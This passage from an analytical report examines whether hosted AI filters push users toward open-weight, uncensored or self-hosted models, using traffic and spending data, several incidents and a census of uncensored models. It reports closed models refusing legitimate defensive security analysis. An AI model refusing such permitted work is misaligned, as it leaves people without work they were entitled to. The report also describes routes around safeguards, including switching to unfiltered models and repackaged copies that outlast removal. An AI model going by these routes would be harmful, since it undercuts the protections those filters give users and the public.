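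*Quantitative Analysis* tracked OpenRouter's traffic through June. Anthropic's share of prompt tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last week of the month, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

The post's numbers support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out (19.1% of 24 trillion) and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, so it had lost only part of the traffic that the launch brought in. The post's daily data also show that an older GLM model was already handling around 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total.

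The cause is even harder to identify because Z.ai began to roll out GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. A strong, cheap new model would probably have gained users that month anyway. The post's totals are also far below the 47.1 trillion tokens that DigitalToday reports for the week to June 15, so its data may be incomplete. The totals stop on June 29, two days before Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier, so they don't cover how users reacted to it.

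Spending data cover a longer period. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its business customers pay for AI. It counts payments to model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight models among others, as a rough sign of open-model use.

| Month in 2026 | Share of AI-spending businesses that pay a model-serving platform | Share of all businesses that pay Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
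| January | 4.5% | Not given |
| June | 5.8% | 42.4% |
| July | 6.1% | 43.5% |
| August | 6.4% | 43.8% |

The share using these platforms grew by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June and by 0.3 points a month in July and August, so there was no surge in the use of open models after the withdrawal or after the stricter classifier arrived. Anthropic gained customers throughout. Its growth slowed in August, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that business adoption of AI was slowing in general, and OpenAI gained even less.

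Most businesses that use the platforms had added a supplier rather than replaced one. In June, 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic, and 96.4% paid Anthropic, OpenAI or both, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Because only 5.8% of businesses that spend money on AI use the platforms, the 3.6% of platform users that paid neither company make up about one in 500 AI-spending businesses, and some of those may never have been customers of either. The platforms' users also spent heavily, with a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for the median AI-spending business.

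These figures could understate how much work has moved to open models. A business that moves nine-tenths of its requests to Kimi still counts as Anthropic's customer if it keeps one subscription. A company that runs GLM on its own servers may not pay any model-serving platform. But the platforms also sell access to closed models, so Ramp thinks actual use of open models is probably lower than its figures.

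Fable 5 sold poorly to these businesses. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July the model accounted for 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on those tokens. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks they won't pay a premium when a cheaper model is good enough. The filters may have contributed, because a programmer whose requests keep falling back to Opus has less reason to pay for Fable. The 30-day data retention rule may have put off others. But customers who wanted to avoid Fable 5 for any of these reasons could choose another Claude model, and many evidently did.

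### When the filter came first

The most convincing evidence that filters cause users to switch models comes from cases where a user switched after a filter blocked a request. In July 2026, staff at the model-sharing company Hugging Face were investigating an attack on its systems and first gave the attack logs to leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code.

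Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and completed the analysis. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys referred to in it, inside the company. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice that other defenders should have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". The disclosure is good evidence of why Hugging Face switched, since the company gives the blocks as its reason and the data benefit as secondary. But Hugging Face has more expertise and hardware than most attack victims, and its business depends on open models.

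In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), computer scientist and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng describes a similar switch. His team asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of OpenWorker, the team's own open-source agent. Codex mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further, while Claude Code offered to continue with a less capable model. The team instead finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

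Ng also has an interest, because he was promoting OpenWorker, which the team used for the review. He also says several security officers have told his team they are frustrated by refusals from closed models, which fits the complaints of the security professionals who signed the letter in June. Neither his account nor the letter shows how many of them changed supplier.

The best-known case among ordinary consumers is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that the Utah startup Latitude launched in late 2019. It gained more than a million players within about two months (Bicknell, in *Latitude Games*). Players typed what their character did, and a model wrote what happened next. From 2020 the game used a powerful commercial model from OpenAI (Simonite, 2021, in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*).

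In 2021 OpenAI found that some players were generating stories about sex with children, and it told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude introduced a filter on April 26. Simonite's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes players getting warnings for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop." Others objected to Latitude's plans to have staff read flagged stories.

NovelAI, a competitor, opened in June, seven weeks after the filter. Its founders came from the AI Dungeon community, according to *NovelAI*, a profile on a website for authors (Paige, 2026). CoreWeave, NovelAI's cloud host, says the service gained 40,000 users in its first three months and let them load their old stories and continue with the same characters. Being able to bring their stories made it much easier for users to leave AI Dungeon.

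Even if all 40,000 came from AI Dungeon, they would equal at most 4% of the million players it had attracted by early 2020. The comparison is rough because nobody has published how many were still playing when the filter took effect. Privacy may have mattered as much as the blocks, since a player who didn't mind the filter could still object to a stranger reading their unpublished fiction.

These players didn't become self-hosters, because NovelAI is a paid, hosted service. Its first models were fine-tuned versions of open-weight models from the research group EleutherAI, which made it possible for a small company to offer an alternative quickly. Latitude eventually relaxed its own rules. In *OpenAI and Filters*, written about two years later, the company says that players rarely have trouble with its filters, that nobody moderates unpublished stories, and that it hopes to regain the trust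 of those it had hurt.

Luka similarly removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbot, Replika, in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. Many users were distressed and said their AI partner had changed personality overnight. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. The reversal suggests that the company feared losing existing customers, but it doesn't show how many had left or where they went. Restoring the old behaviour also gave those customers a reason to stay.

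### Uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, found in a search of Hugging Face by the security company 10a Labs covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Most of the copies are compressed versions that fit on ordinary computers.

At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original, and 61% of them had published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, as three accounts made 52% of all copies. One of the three accounts takes requests from the public. After a free tool automated the process in late 2025, production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338.

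Removing a model from Hugging Face is therefore not very effective. Each original has about 2.4 copies, usually under someone else's account and sometimes on another site. If a model exists in three places and the sites have an 80% chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance that all three disappear is 0.8³, or about 51%, and even then the model survives on the computers of people who have downloaded it. Hugging Face no longer carries the account that made 936 of the copies, but 10a Labs says those models still circulate. It considers the few large repackagers the bottleneck in the supply, so acting against them would affect more models than pursuing the hundreds of original producers.

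10a Labs looked for evidence of demand and found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

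The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The faster growth began in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, and 10a Labs connects it to the spread of Ollama, a program that lets people install a model with a single command. If that is right, use grew more because of convenience than because of frustration with hosted filters. Most of the applications have a small following. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of seven each.

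The counts have weaknesses. An AI model sorted all the repositories, and nobody checked a sample by hand to see how often it was wrong. 10a Labs counted published repositories, not distinct models, and couldn't observe private use. Its figures don't show how many people run an uncensored model, or whether a hosted service had ever refused them anything.

Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models to people who don't want to run their own. Its 144 text, image, video and audio models also include mainstream ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It paid the developer of a popular family of uncensored models to adapt a model from the French company Mistral, and reports that the adapted model refuses only 2.2% of requests. Its main uncensored text model is cheap, at $0.20 per million input tokens.

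Volunteers made 73 copies of the model that Venice commissioned, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used the model or Venice's API. Like any host, Venice could close an account or stop offering the model, but it could no longer withdraw the model from everyone.

### What it costs to run a model

The first requirement for self-hosting is enough memory to hold the model's parameters:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

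Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing them to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to a quarter, but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 753 billion parameters (GLM-5.2) | 1,506 GB | About 377 GB |

A small, compressed model fits on an ordinary laptop. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so a typical home user of an uncensored model is running something far weaker than GLM-5.2, let alone Fable 5.

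GLM-5.2 needs a server with several graphics processors. Its compressed weights would fit on five processors with 80 GB of memory each, but a standard server with eight leaves room for the text that the model is working on. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. At the hosted price of $4.40 per million output tokens, the same money would buy about 4 billion tokens, enough for 4 million answers of 1,000 tokens. Including charges for input would lower the number of answers somewhat.

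A company with less traffic than that would save money by paying a host to run the same model. Low prices can therefore explain why so many businesses use open-weight models through a host, but a small business that runs one itself must have another reason, such as avoiding filters or keeping data in-house.

Renting the server for a short time is much cheaper, at about $1,150 for a security team that needs two days to investigate an attack. Many companies can afford that, but they need someone who knows how to set the server up. Activant Capital (2026), an investment firm, calls this setup work a "DevOps tax", because developers have to choose and reserve processors and attach fast storage before they can use the model. This is hard to learn during an incident, so Hugging Face's advice to prepare in advance is sensible.

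### What users gain and what they lose

Firms that adopt open-weight models give several reasons besides price. Nolan lists fine-tuning, greater control, and more assurance that a supplier won't use their data to train a competing product. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives a similar list. Neither mentions filters, although "control" could include them. These are summaries by a journalist and an advocacy group, not a survey that asked companies to rank their reasons, so they can't show how often a block was the deciding reason.

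Two of Nolan's examples relied on fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to review documents, work it had given to Claude. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said a specialised model can do such work well at lower cost. The legal AI company Harvey, whose investors include OpenAI, trained its own model on top of Kimi K3 and reported better results than Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Neither company cited refusals as a reason.

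A self-hosted model also doesn't change unless the user changes it, so a provider's new rules couldn't have stopped Mike Loukides's news-reading agent. Users who only switch hosts get less of this protection because the new host can add filters, raise its prices or drop the model. They can still take the same weights to another company.

Users who switch to open-weight models mainly lose capability, since the best of these models are some months behind the best closed ones. That matters less for work that the closed model won't do. The security consultant who wants exploit code for a client's server can't use Fable 5 at full strength without approval. The realistic alternatives are an older Claude model with its own restrictions, an open-weight model today, or Red Team Access after about three weeks. Claude may still be the better tool for the rest of the job, such as writing the report,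 which would explain why so many businesses pay for both kinds of model.

Self-hosting also makes users responsible for security. They have to restrict access to the server, install updates and respond when it fails, without a provider's help. A person who downloads a repackaged model has to trust that a stranger hasn't tampered with it. A hospital that moves patient records from Anthropic's servers to a badly protected one of its own reduces the risk of exposure through Anthropic but increases the risk of a breach in its own systems.

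Users who switch to a self-hosted model lose useful safeguards along with the annoying ones. If a thief uses an employee's password to misuse a hosted model, the provider may notice, but a company that hosts its own model would have to build monitoring to detect this. The maker of a homework helper that runs on a self-hosted model would also need to add age checks and a procedure for responding to suicidal users before offering it to children.

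People who run an AI companion at home can avoid the sudden change that upset Replika's users. Nobody else can read their conversations, which also means nobody will notice if they are in danger. An adult may reasonably accept that risk. A teenager who installs an uncensored model also escapes every parental control that OpenAI has introduced since the Raines sued, and their parents may have no account to check.
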